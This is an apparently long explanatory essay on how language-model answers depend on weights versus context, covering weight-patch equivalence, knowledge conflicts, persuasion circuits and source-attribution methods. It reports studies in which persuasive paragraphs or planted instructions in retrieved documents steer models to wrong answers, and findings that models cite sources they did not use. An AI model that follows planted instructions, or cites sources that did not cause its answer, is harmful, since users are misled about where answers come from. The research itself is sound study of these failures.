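Testing whether written reasoning affects an answer therefore takes a different experiment from testing whether it reports the cause truthfully. Suppose the shop's assistant writes, "The returns page gives 30 days, and this is the current policy," before it replies to the customer. An engineer can resample that sentence to see whether the reply depends on it. She has to change the page to see whether the reply depends on the page, as the sentence suggests. She may find that the reply depends on the page but that the remark about current policy makes no difference.

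The model had only the passage in its context, so even if its written reasoning was perfectly truthful, she could not have learned from it that the search had passed over a newer page or that the staff had forgotten to delete the old one.

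## Is there a real difference between what is in the weights and what is in the context?

If an engineer takes the old returns page out of the context, a change to the weights can make up for the missing page, for one token at a time. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Learning without training*. If a page and a change of weights are interchangeable, it may seem arbitrary to count the weights as part of the model but not the page.

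### Replacing a page with a patch

A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer produces a vector for the current token, and a feedforward network then processes that vector, first multiplying it by a weight matrix *W*. (This is not the matrix that produces the model's final scores.) In the simplest case, the context can influence the feedforward network only by changing the vector it receives.

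Let *a* be the attention layer's output for a token without the context, and *a* + *d* its output with the context. Dherin and colleagues looked for the smallest change to *W* that would let the feedforward network start from *a* and still get the result it would have got from *a* + *d*. The answer is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(Wd)\,a^T}{|a|^2}$$

Here $a^T$ is *a* written as a row, and $|a|^2$ is the sum of the squares of its entries, which must not be zero. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Since $a^Ta = |a|^2$, the patched matrix does what it should:

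$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + Wd = W(a + d)$$

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad a + d = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The context has added *d* = (0, 2), so *Wd* = (2, 2). Since $|a|^2$ is 1, the patch is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

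With the context, the original matrix turns (1, 2) into (4, 2). The patched matrix produces the same output from (1, 0) without the context. Everything after this step is the same in both runs.

A second token has attention output (0, 1) without the context and (2, 1) with it. The correct result is *W* times (2, 1), which is (5, 1), but the patched matrix turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), as the original matrix would. The first token's patch has no effect on vectors at right angles to (1, 0), so the second token needs its own patch.

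In this example, adding the two patches would give a matrix that is right for both tokens. But it would turn a third token's (1, 1) into (9, 3), which is correct only if the context moves that token's attention output to (3, 3). When vectors have *n* entries, one patch can always be right for *n* tokens whose vectors are linearly independent. With more tokens, one patch generally can't be right for all of them.

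In real blocks, the attention output also bypasses the feedforward network and is added to its output. Dherin and colleagues account for this by adding *d* to another set of weights, the bias at the end of the block, and they patch every block in the stack the same way. In a 10-layer transformer trained on a simple regression task, the block outputs in the two runs differed by only about one millionth.

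### Does it work for current models?

Many recent models have no such bias, and their feedforward networks are more complex. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to these designs. In Google's Gemma models, for example, the patch changes two matrices and a list of scaling factors in every block.

They tested it by giving Gemma 3 1B prompts such as a request for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The original model's context contained the prompt and everything the model had written so far. The patched model had neither, but the researchers computed a new patch for every token to stand in for both. Whenever the two models ranked different tokens highest, the researchers made the patched model continue with the original's token, so that one difference could not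 lead to others.

With 32-bit numbers, the two models chose the same token every time. With bfloat16, a less precise format, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, because the formula for the scaling factors can divide by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the patch raised agreement to 100%. Falcon-7B, a model with a different design, matched perfectly in both formats. The method also worked on the larger Gemma 3 4B with an image in the context.

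Each token still needs its own patch. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, also found that the patch varies with the position in the text and with the block. Dherin and colleagues conclude that no single fixed weight change can exactly represent a context in a general transformer.

### One patch for every token

An approximate patch may still be good enough. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma 3 1B on a few examples with and without a prompt, and recorded how the prompt changed the attention outputs. They calculated a single patch that came closest to reproducing those changes across all the examples, and left it in the weights. The table compares the original model with the prompt to the patched model without it. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for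 translation, where they measure similarity in meaning.

| Task | Original model with prompt | Patched model without prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up a value in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |

The patch also taught the model to rewrite offensive sentences. It reduced their measured toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, about as much as the written instruction did, although its rewrites were less similar in meaning to the reference versions.

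The arithmetic patch needed only ten examples. The model could already add and multiply, so the patch only had to convey which to do. The model could presumably also name many capitals, but on that task the patch was a much poorer substitute for the instruction.

The dictionary is the closest of these tasks to the returns page, because the model could not have learned its entries in training. The 91% accuracy was on questions with the same wordings that Mazzawi and colleagues used to compute the patch. When they reworded the questions, accuracy fell to 42.7%. With a four-entry dictionary, it fell from 100% to 83.3%. They attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the patch was too closely tied to particular phrasings. They give no score for the original model on the reworded questions, but it would be surprising if a model with the dictionary in its context did that badly.

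An instruction can sometimes be moved from the context into the weights with little loss, but a set of facts may be much less useful after the move. For example, customers can ask about returns in many ways, and a patch to the weights made from three phrasings might fail on a fourth.

### Prompts as programs

A different argument for taking the context seriously comes from the theory of computation. A computer's processor stays the same while its owner loads one program after another. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a transformer can work the same way. They constructed a single transformer, Γ, such that for every function φ that a computer can calculate, there is a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ that makes Γ calculate it. Leaving out the steps that translate inputs and outputs into and out of tokens, the result is

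$$\Gamma(\pi_\varphi, x) = \varphi(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ on which } \varphi \text{ is defined}$$

The same weights are used for every function, with a prompt that depends on the function but not on the input. The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction moves along a tape, writes a digit, jumps to another instruction depending on whether the current digit is 0 or 1, or halts. As in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the tokens that the transformer writes serve as the machine's memory. A computation of *t* steps takes at most about *t* log *t* tokens.

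The transformer can't have memorised all the functions, because there are infinitely many of them and it has a finite number of weights. The prompt can't just list the answers either, because it is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs. But Qiu and colleagues chose the weights by hand and assumed exact arithmetic and an idealised form of attention, so their proof doesn't show that any trained model works this way.

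Other researchers have tested trained models. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) reported a prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a system that can run any program. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) did the same for one of Meta's Llama 4 models, with a smaller system of 1,857 rules. The researchers could check every rule because each one takes two symbols and produces one or two.

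In these experiments, the model runs the program together with code that keeps a growing string of symbols, shows the model two of them at a time and appends the model's output to the end. The prompt makes the model follow the rules, and the string contains the program and serves as its memory. The universal computer is therefore the whole system of model, prompt, code and string, and much of what decides its output is outside the weights.

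Lewandowski and colleagues also managed this with untrained networks that had random weights. They trained only a codebook that translated the symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program, since people can write the instructions in ordinary language, but doesn't let it compute anything it couldn't compute before. The codebook encodes the symbols one at a time, so the random network still has to combine the two symbols in each rule. This partly answers a critic who might object that the trained codebook does some of the computation.

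### A chip and its games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand. The Apple I used this chip, and Atari's early games console used a nearly identical version. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and could exactly simulate it starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

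In one experiment, the researchers disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. All three started when any one of 1,565 transistors was disabled, and none started when any one of another 1,560 was disabled. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. A researcher might conclude that one of these 385 transistors was specific to Donkey Kong.

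Jonas and Kording call this type of finding "grossly misleading". The transistors perform simple functions, such as helping to add two numbers, and the result probably would not carry over to other games. They also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of these had a direct role in setting it.

Jonas and Kording were criticising methods of analysis that failed to reveal how the chip was organised even with perfect data. Their experiment also shows that understanding the chip is not enough to explain what it does. The same chip ran all three games, so an engineer who understood every transistor would still have to look at the program to explain why Donkey Kong appeared rather than Pitfall. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation,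 which an experimenter could arrange only by controlling the program.

Suppose an interpretability researcher disables attention heads one at a time while a model answers customers' questions. She might find a head that matters for questions about returns but not for questions about opening hours. If she then changes the documents and questions, she may find that the head copies numbers of any kind, and that answering the original questions about opening hours happened not to require it.

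The comparison with a chip has limits, however, because the weights are much more than a neutral machine for running prompts. A processor's designers decide exactly what each instruction does, but nobody decided exactly what a model would do on reading "answer from the retrieved passages". Researchers have to find out, and the answer depends on the weights. Lewandowski and colleagues' conclusion supports this, since they credit training with making ordinary language work as a program. The weights also store knowledge, whereas the 6502 contains no part of Donkey Kong.

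### Same output, different mechanism

A defender of the weights-only claim could use the theorem to argue that the returns page amounts to a change of weights, so an internal explanation already covers it. But the patch depends on *d*, the difference the context makes, and researchers have to run the model with the page to find it. Correcting the page would change the patch without changing the trained weights. Someone who explains the "30" by citing the patch still has to explain why the patch produces "30" rather than "14", and the reason is what the page said.

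Equal outputs also don't show that two runs work in the same way. Dherin and colleagues describe the patched run as a computation that is "never performed on the hardware". Goldwaser and colleagues caution that their proof doesn't show that a transformer carries out this procedure when it reads a prompt. The patch also isn't unique. In the numerical example, a matrix with 2 in all four places also gives (4, 2) for the first token. For the second token, it gives (3, 3), while the smallest patch gives (1, 1).

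Blocking attention to the returns passage could distinguish the two mechanisms. In the ordinary run, this should make "30" less likely. In the patched run, it would do nothing because there is no passage to read. The patched network would still pass a test of explanatory faithfulness that compared only the activations passed between blocks, because those match. The activations differ inside each block, where the attention output is *a* in one run and *a* + *d* in the other.

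The theorem is also too general to explain why trained models learn well from context, since it holds for networks with random weights and for networks that read the context without attention. Dherin and colleagues show that the patches change from token to token as if the network were learning by gradient descent, the usual training method. They admit that this is partly algebra, because any series of additions to the weights can be written that way. Their experiments are better evidence. In a small transformer trained on regression problems, the patches closely resembled the changes that actual training on the same examples produced.

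Over a longer period, weights and context differ in how long they last, how widely they apply and who can change them. A defender of the extended-mechanism claim might take the theorem to show that there is no real boundary between them, but it shows only that either could have produced the same result for one token.

| | How long it lasts | What it affects | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
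| Trained weights | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Every conversation with the model | The provider, or anyone with a copy of the weights |
| Lasting patch | Until someone removes it | Every conversation with the patched copy | Whoever controls that copy |
| Shop's instructions | Until the shop rewrites them | Every conversation with the shop's assistant | The shop |
| Retrieved passage | While it stays in the context | Conversations in which the search returns it | Anyone who can edit the document store |
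| Customer's message | While it stays in the context | That conversation | The customer |

These differences don't always match the distinction between weights and context. The shop's instructions are part of the context, but they may stay the same for longer than the provider keeps a version of the model. A firm could also load a patch for one customer and remove it an hour later. Someone told only that "it was in the weights" or "it was in the context" would lack information needed to predict the next reply.

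Imagine two shops whose assistants give the same customer the same wrong answer about returns with the same probability. The first shop still has an old returns page in its document store, and it can fix the error by deleting that page. The second shop used a patch last year to put its returns policy into the weights, so its assistant may say "30 days" even without a search, and deleting the page changes nothing. To correct it, somebody has to remove the patch or compute a new one, then check that the fix works for questions worded differently.

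## When a document contradicts what the model learned, which one explains the answer?

Suppose the shop whose model learned the old returns policy adds a page with the new policy to its document store. When the search returns that page, the model has a 30-day return period from its training and a 14-day one from the page. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. They have created many thousands of them to find out which source the model follows and what inside the model determines this.

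Most of these experiments have the same design. Researchers ask a question without any document and keep it only if the model answers correctly from stored knowledge. They ask again with a passage that gives a different answer, and count how often each answer comes out. In notation close to that of *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), they compare

$$P_\theta(a \mid q) \quad \text{with} \quad P_\theta(a \mid q, d)$$

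where *q* is the question, *a* an answer and *d* the document. Finally, they alter activations to see which changes make the other answer win.

A passage can contradict what a model learned only if the model already knows an answer. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested some small models that rarely answered from memory when a passage named the wrong author of a book. These models could not name any of the authors without the passage, so the passage had nothing to contradict.

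### Two heads and a knob

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with each other's capitals to make 62,992 prompts, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, gave the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the real capital 43%. It gave the real capital more often for countries that appeared more often in the training text.

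Yu and colleagues then calculated how much each of the model's 384 attention heads favoured one city over the other. They picked a head that favoured the stored answer and multiplied its value vectors, the information it passes on, by −0.7. The model then gave the city in the prompt 86.2% of the time and the real capital 4% of the time. They had less success pushing the model towards the real capital, which it gave at most 50% of the time. On a second dataset with many kinds of facts, the same change made both answers rarer and invalid answers more common. The head mostly promotes geographical words, so it is probably a source of place names rather than a general switch between stored and supplied knowledge.

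Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2 small, they multiplied two heads' attention to the false answer by five, which raised the share of true answers, such as "Apple", from 4% to 50%. The heads did this by making "Google" less likely, and barely affected "Apple".

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results but found that they held only narrowly. Over half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many of those used a product name that includes the maker, such as "Microsoft Office 2007". For most other subjects, the model still usually gave the false answer after the intervention. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, interventions on the most influential heads raised true answers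 only from 15% to 22%. They also reworded the end of the prompt as a question, "What company developed iPhone?" This raised GPT-2 small's share of true answers from 5% to about 50% without changing any head.

*From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) concluded that Llama and Phi models rely only minimally on stored knowledge when they have a passage to read, and take a "shortcut" through the supplied text. A related study, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), traced over 1,200 known facts through Llama 2 and Phi-2. With a passage present, less information reached the answer from the subject named in the question, and more came from the answer's own words in the passage. This suggests that a model may use a document even when it could have answered without one, which bears on the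 redundancy problem that Smart and colleagues raised about Digital Andy. But *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) summarises other studies as showing that models often ignore the documents they are given.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a general switch. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the sentence "The capital of France is London", asked for the capital, and added an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. After further training on such prompts, the model gave the right answer to both versions 95% of the time. Minder and colleagues then searched the activations after layer 16 for a single direction *u* that carried the instruction. To set it by hand, they removed whatever the activation vector *h* had along *u* and put in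 a fixed amount *c*:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set *c* to 6 for "follow the context" and −6 for "ignore it". The model got both answers right for 83% of the prompts. The same direction worked for 73% of prompts in the version of the model without the extra training, so the direction did not come entirely from that training. The direction worked best when the model could copy the answer from the passage, and less well when the passage changed only one step of a calculation.

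### The same question with a different passage

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated Yu's experiment on 31 models, up to Qwen3-32B, and added other kinds of facts. Larger models did tend to keep to stored answers more often. The link with how common a country is appeared in only 17 of the models, and was absent from the largest. Small changes to the prompt or the training could reverse the result:

| Change | Effect |
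|---|---|
| A fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaces the single false sentence | All 31 models follow the text more often, typically by 19 percentage points |
| 128 tokens about plant cells come between the false sentence and the question | Pythia-2.8B follows the text 93% of the time instead of 29%; some Qwen3 and Ministral models follow it much less often |
| The question becomes "Of course, the capital of Poland is" | Stored answers in Qwen3-14B shift by at least 80 points |
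| Developers train the model to follow instructions | Stored capitals become 41 points more common in Ministral-3 and 10 points less common in Qwen3 |

In some models, the plant-cell text affected the answer more than anything in the false sentence did, even though it has nothing to do with capitals. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that a model has no stable preference for one source. Their longest filler was only 1,024 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about an assistant that reads whole manuals.

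Differences between passages may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares work from 2021, in which models kept to stored answers 47% of the time, with work from 2024, in which they followed the passage 96% of the time. The 2021 researchers swapped one name in an existing passage, while the 2024 researchers used fluent text that supported the false answer throughout. In the shop example, a model might be less likely to follow the old page with "30" changed to "14" than a page written from scratch about the new policy.

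*Task Matters* (2025) varied plausibility by taking passages that contradicted a model's answer and having another model rewrite them to make the contradiction less believable. According to *Three Regimes*, plausible contradictions reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on tasks that required stored knowledge. The effect can almost disappear when the task is only to put supplied data into words. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), models wrote sentences from true and false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. The main judge, another language model, rated the texts based on false facts 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With a different judge model, the effect was three to four times as large.

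### From a word in the passage to a wrong answer

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traced the influence of a passage from its words to the model's answer. Each question had four options, A to D. The two versions of each prompt differed only in the text before the options, which was either a neutral sentence or a paragraph that argued for a particular wrong option by appealing to logic, authority or emotion. The researchers kept the questions that all four of their models answered correctly after the neutral sentence. From these, they selected the cases for each model where the paragraph made it switch to that wrong option.

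They first ran Llama 3 on the persuasive version while replacing one component's output with its output from the neutral version, and repeated this for every attention head and feedforward layer. Most replacements changed almost nothing, but replacing the output of one head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct option by 47 percentage points on average.

Sun and colleagues next tested how the paragraph had changed this head. A head's attention determines which tokens it draws on, and separate weights determine what it passes on from them. When they restored only the attention from the neutral run, the probability of the correct option still rose by 42 points. So the paragraph worked mainly by shifting the head's attention from the correct option to the wrong one, and the head copied whichever option it attended to.

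A single quantity at each option's tokens largely controlled that attention. When the researchers raised it for a chosen option, the model picked that option more often. To find its source, they replaced key words in the paragraph, such as "Nigeria", with anonymous substitutes and ran the model on both versions. When they inserted activations from the anonymised run into a few earlier layers of the original run, the correct answer became more likely. Inserting the original activations into the anonymised run made the wrong answer more likely. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers held the later heads' attention fixed during these exchanges, as expected if the influence passes through those heads.

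These exchanges satisfy Craver and colleagues' revised test better than multiplying a head by −0.7 does, because the activations come from runs on real prompts and the researchers tried both directions. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and also when the models had to choose the best of four web documents, one of which had an added instruction to favour it. But they studied only cases where the persuasion had worked, and only multiple-choice questions, so an assistant that writes "You have 30 days" in its own words may use other heads.

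The explanation was good enough to suggest a repair. A small correction to the decisive heads raised accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12 to 41 points, depending on the model, and left about 95% of the decisions on neutral prompts unchanged. Nobody had to find and delete the misleading paragraphs. That matters for a search engine, which can't edit every misleading page on the web the way a shop can delete an old page of its own.

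### What training changes

In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) examined how models come to treat the same document differently, as A and B did with the old returns page. They trained one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in nine ways.

They averaged the model's activations over the cases where it followed the passage and subtracted the average over the cases where it gave its stored answer. This gave a direction much like Minder's knob. They then trained copies of the model, and the most effective method rewarded the model for preferring, in each pair of answers, the one that agreed with the passage. Among answers that matched either source, the share that matched the passage rose from 58.6% to 96.4% on questions of the type used in training.

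The direction taken from the model before training still controlled how often the trained model followed the passage. Subtracting it reduced that rate to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% when the researchers subtracted a random direction of the same size. Some of the answers that stopped following the passage didn't match what the model had learned either, so the subtraction also did some general damage. Adding the direction to the untrained model raised its rate from 46.7% to 56.9%, about a third of the way to the trained model's 75.9% on the same questions. The eight heads with the most influence on these conflicts were also nearly the same before and after training. Much of the training therefore seems to have strengthened parts the model already had.

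Gupta and Gupta tested models of up to 7 billion weights. Their method of scoring answers agreed only moderately with a model that judged the same answers. They also started from a model already trained to follow instructions, so the direction may come from that earlier training.

### When the system looks for its own documents

In most of these experiments, a researcher gives the model one chosen passage, but a search often returns several, and they may disagree. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes HoH, a 2025 test by Ouyang and colleagues in which the searched collection contains both outdated and current documents about the same fact. The outdated documents made answers worse even when the search also returned the current ones. The shop could therefore add a correct page that the search finds, and still get wrong answers until somebody removed the old page.

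*BlindToChange* also describes a 2026 study by Wallat and colleagues of facts that had recently changed. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that a fact might have changed, almost only for facts that had. This reasoning rarely affected the final answer.

An agent that decides when to search may never retrieve the document that would correct it. For example, Argentina were football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. An agent whose weights still favour Argentina has to treat that answer as possibly out of date before it will look for a newer one. *BlindToChange* tests this situation. If the agent doesn't search, the weights help explain the wrong answer in two ways, because they produced "Argentina" and didn't prompt a search.

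Conflicts can also start in the middle of a task. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) extends the standard experiment to tasks that take many steps of searching and computation, where a tool result may contradict the model's stored knowledge or a claim the model wrote earlier. In the second case, one of the conflicting documents is the model's own text, not something supplied from outside. The paper compares these tasks with similar ones on which the model was confidently correct or had no strong opinion beforehand.

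### Is the document only input?

Minder and colleagues' results suggest a rough formula for the answer to a question *q*. If *k* is the position of the knob,

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{what the document says about } q & \text{if } k \text{ is high} \\ \text{what the weights store about } q & \text{if } k \text{ is low} \end{cases}$$

With *k* high, the model answers "London" if the passage names London and "Rome" if it names Rome, so the position of the knob alone does not determine the city. Minder and colleagues used such pairs of passages to find the later layers that carry information about the city. With *k* low, the model answers "Paris" in both cases. The document's content therefore explains why the model answered London rather than Rome, while the weights explain why it answered Paris when it used stored knowledge. In both cases, an internal explanation is needed to show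 how the model came to use one source rather than the other.

Sun and colleagues reason similarly about their own circuit. They conclude that the cause of the switch must be in the inputs, because the weights of the decisive heads are the same with and without the persuasive paragraph.

A defender of the weights-only claim can reply that the document is merely input, and that an account of how a calculator multiplies need not mention which keys somebody pressed. That is fair about the method of multiplying, but the display reads 63 rather than 72 because somebody typed 7 × 9 rather than 8 × 9.

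The calculator comparison also makes documents look simpler than they are, because a passage supplies a candidate answer and its wording also affects *k*. Typing a different digit doesn't make a calculator ignore what was typed. The defender could say that this influence runs through the network too, as Sun and colleagues showed, and that a complete internal theory would give *k* for any document. To give an answer, such a theory would still need the document, and existing theories cover a narrow range of documents. Fouilhé and colleagues cite 2025 work by Li and colleagues, who found that heads which favour the passage and heads which favour stored knowledge can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

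A document can help explain an answer that contradicts it. If the second shop's assistant still answers "30 days" when given the new page, the figure came from the weights. But the page may be part of the reason the assistant still gave that figure, for example because it gives the new period in a short note while the rest of the text reads as though nothing had changed. The shop could test this by rewriting the whole page to reflect the 14-day limit and asking again.

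## How can an output be traced to particular documents, tool results or training examples?

Before the shop can rewrite the page behind a wrong answer, it has to identify that page. A search may return ten passages. Any of these, the instructions and earlier messages in the context, or something in the model's training text might have led it to answer "30 days".

### Removing sources from the context

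The simplest test is to delete one source from the context, run the model again and see how far the probability of the original reply falls. A source can be a document, a paragraph or a single sentence. The engineer doesn't let the model write a new reply. She keeps the old one and calculates how probable it would have been with the shorter context. If *C* is the context, *q* the question, *R* the reply and $s_i$ the source, then

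$$\text{score}_i = \log p(R \mid C, q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without } s_i, q)$$

This is an interventionist test of the passage. Deleting the page from the document store is a different test, because the search would then return another passage instead.

Removing sources one at a time takes a run for each, which is expensive if the context has hundreds of sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random subsets instead. For each run they keep or drop every source with equal chance and record the probability *f*(*v*) of the original reply. Here *v* is a list with a 1 for each source that stayed and a 0 for each that went. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

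$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of source *i*. The left side is the log-odds of the reply, which suits a sum of this kind because it can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. To find the weights from *n* runs, they use a standard method called LASSO. Writing *g*(*v*) for the log-odds, it minimises

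$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(g(v^{(k)}) - b - w\cdot v^{(k)}\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

The last term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sources, and it lets the method score more sources than it has runs. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the reply.

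Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on questions and news summaries with two small models. With 32 runs, it did at least as well as removing sources one at a time, and better than ranking sentences by the model's attention weights. When they planted a malicious instruction in the context and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

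*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces a successor called AT2, which scores sources using attention weights. It learns how much to rely on each attention head by comparing the head's attention with the effects of removing sources in 2,000 examples. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. Scoring the sources of a new reply then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as accurate as ContextCite's.

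*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies theoretically how many runs are enough to guarantee a good estimate of each source's individual score, if the model's behaviour is sufficiently stable.

No method is clearly the most accurate. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared four methods by removing the sources each ranked highest and measuring how much of the accuracy gained from the context was lost. With Llama 3 8B, removing the top source eliminated 75% of the gain for TracLLM, 38% for ContextCite and AttriBoT, and 6% for TokenShapley. Removing the top three eliminated 50% for ContextCite and 38% for TracLLM. Oddly, TracLLM's loss was smaller with three sources removed than with one, so I wouldn't read much into small differences here.

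### Two pages with the same mistake

Suppose the shop has two old pages, one about returns and one about delivery, and both give the returns period as 30 days. Suppose also that the model answers "30 days" with probability 0.95 if either page or both are in the context, and 0.05 if neither is. Deleting just one page leaves the probability at 0.95, so each page scores 0. Someone who looked only at these scores would conclude that the pages had no effect on the answer.

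The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this. Like the earlier split of credit between the model and the page, it averages how much each source adds over every order in which the sources could arrive. If *N* is the set of all *n* sources and *P*(*S*) is the probability of the reply with only the sources in *S*, the value of source *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[P(S \cup \{i\}) - P(S)\big]$$

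Whichever page comes first raises the probability by 0.90, and the other adds nothing. Each page comes first in half of the orders, so each adds 0.45 on average.

| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one page and keep the other | 0 | Would removing this page alone change the reply? |
| Remove both pages | 0.90 | How much do the pages matter together? |
| Shapley value of each page | 0.45 | What is each page's share if we split the 0.90 between them? |

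An engineer who wants to fix the reply needs the first two rows. The Shapley value could mislead her, because if a third page had the same mistake, each page's value would fall to 0.30 even though she would have three pages to correct. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) treats this fall as an advantage, because its method is meant for paying people for their documents and the lower values should discourage duplicates.

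ContextCite would find both pages, since some of its random subsets leave out both. If we fit its formula to all four combinations without the penalty, each page gets a positive weight of about 2.94. But a sum can't represent "either page is enough", so the fitted formula predicts a probability of 0.19 with neither page, 0.81 with one and 0.99 with both.

The computation needed for exact Shapley values also grows quickly with the number of sources, because twenty sources have over a million subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by having a language model score how well each source supports each main point of the answer, then calculating the shares from those scores. That may be a fair way to pay publishers, but it measures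 how well a source agrees with the answer, not whether the model that wrote the answer used the source.

Duplicates can also distort the tests researchers use to compare these methods. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark that picks its correct answers by masking parts of a document and discards ambiguous cases. The benchmark had kept 68% of the single-page questions whose fact appeared once, but 37% of those whose fact appeared again elsewhere. The second group had only 30 questions, but a method could evidently do well on such a benchmark and still struggle with duplicates like the shop's two pages.

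Trinh and colleagues point out that a passage can also support an answer and still score close to zero because the fact is already in the model's weights. To test this, they compared the rankings of sources before and after training a model on some of the material. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the method. None of the four methods reliably identified the passages that contained something the model had already learned. A low score may therefore mean that the passage is irrelevant, that another passage repeats it, or that the model already knew what it says.

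### Citations and causes

The citations that many assistants print beside each statement may not show what caused an answer, because a page can support an answer without having caused it. If the model had learned "30 days" in training, it could write that figure from memory and then cite the old returns page because the page agrees. A page can also cause an answer that it doesn't support, for example if the shop allows exchanges within 30 days and the model mistakes this for the returns policy. A check for support would approve the citation of the returns page and miss the exchanges page. A removal test should show that the exchanges page affected the answer and the returns page didn't.

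Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that for up to 57% of citations, the model had not actually used the cited document. To test for this, they copied words from the model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asked the question again.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter model with better controls. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still in the context. Citations moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. Khan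 and Bhuyan acknowledge that the passage did contain the added words by then, so a model that cited it may only have been following instructions. The result shows that wording can change which source a model cites, but it is weaker evidence about where the answers came from.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date or other value everywhere in the retrieved passages, so that the passages contradicted what the models had learned in training. The smallest of the six models gave the original value from memory in 1.2% of answers, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 15.7%. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these answers from memory still included a citation. Standard software for checking whether a passage supports a statement did no better than chance at detecting them.

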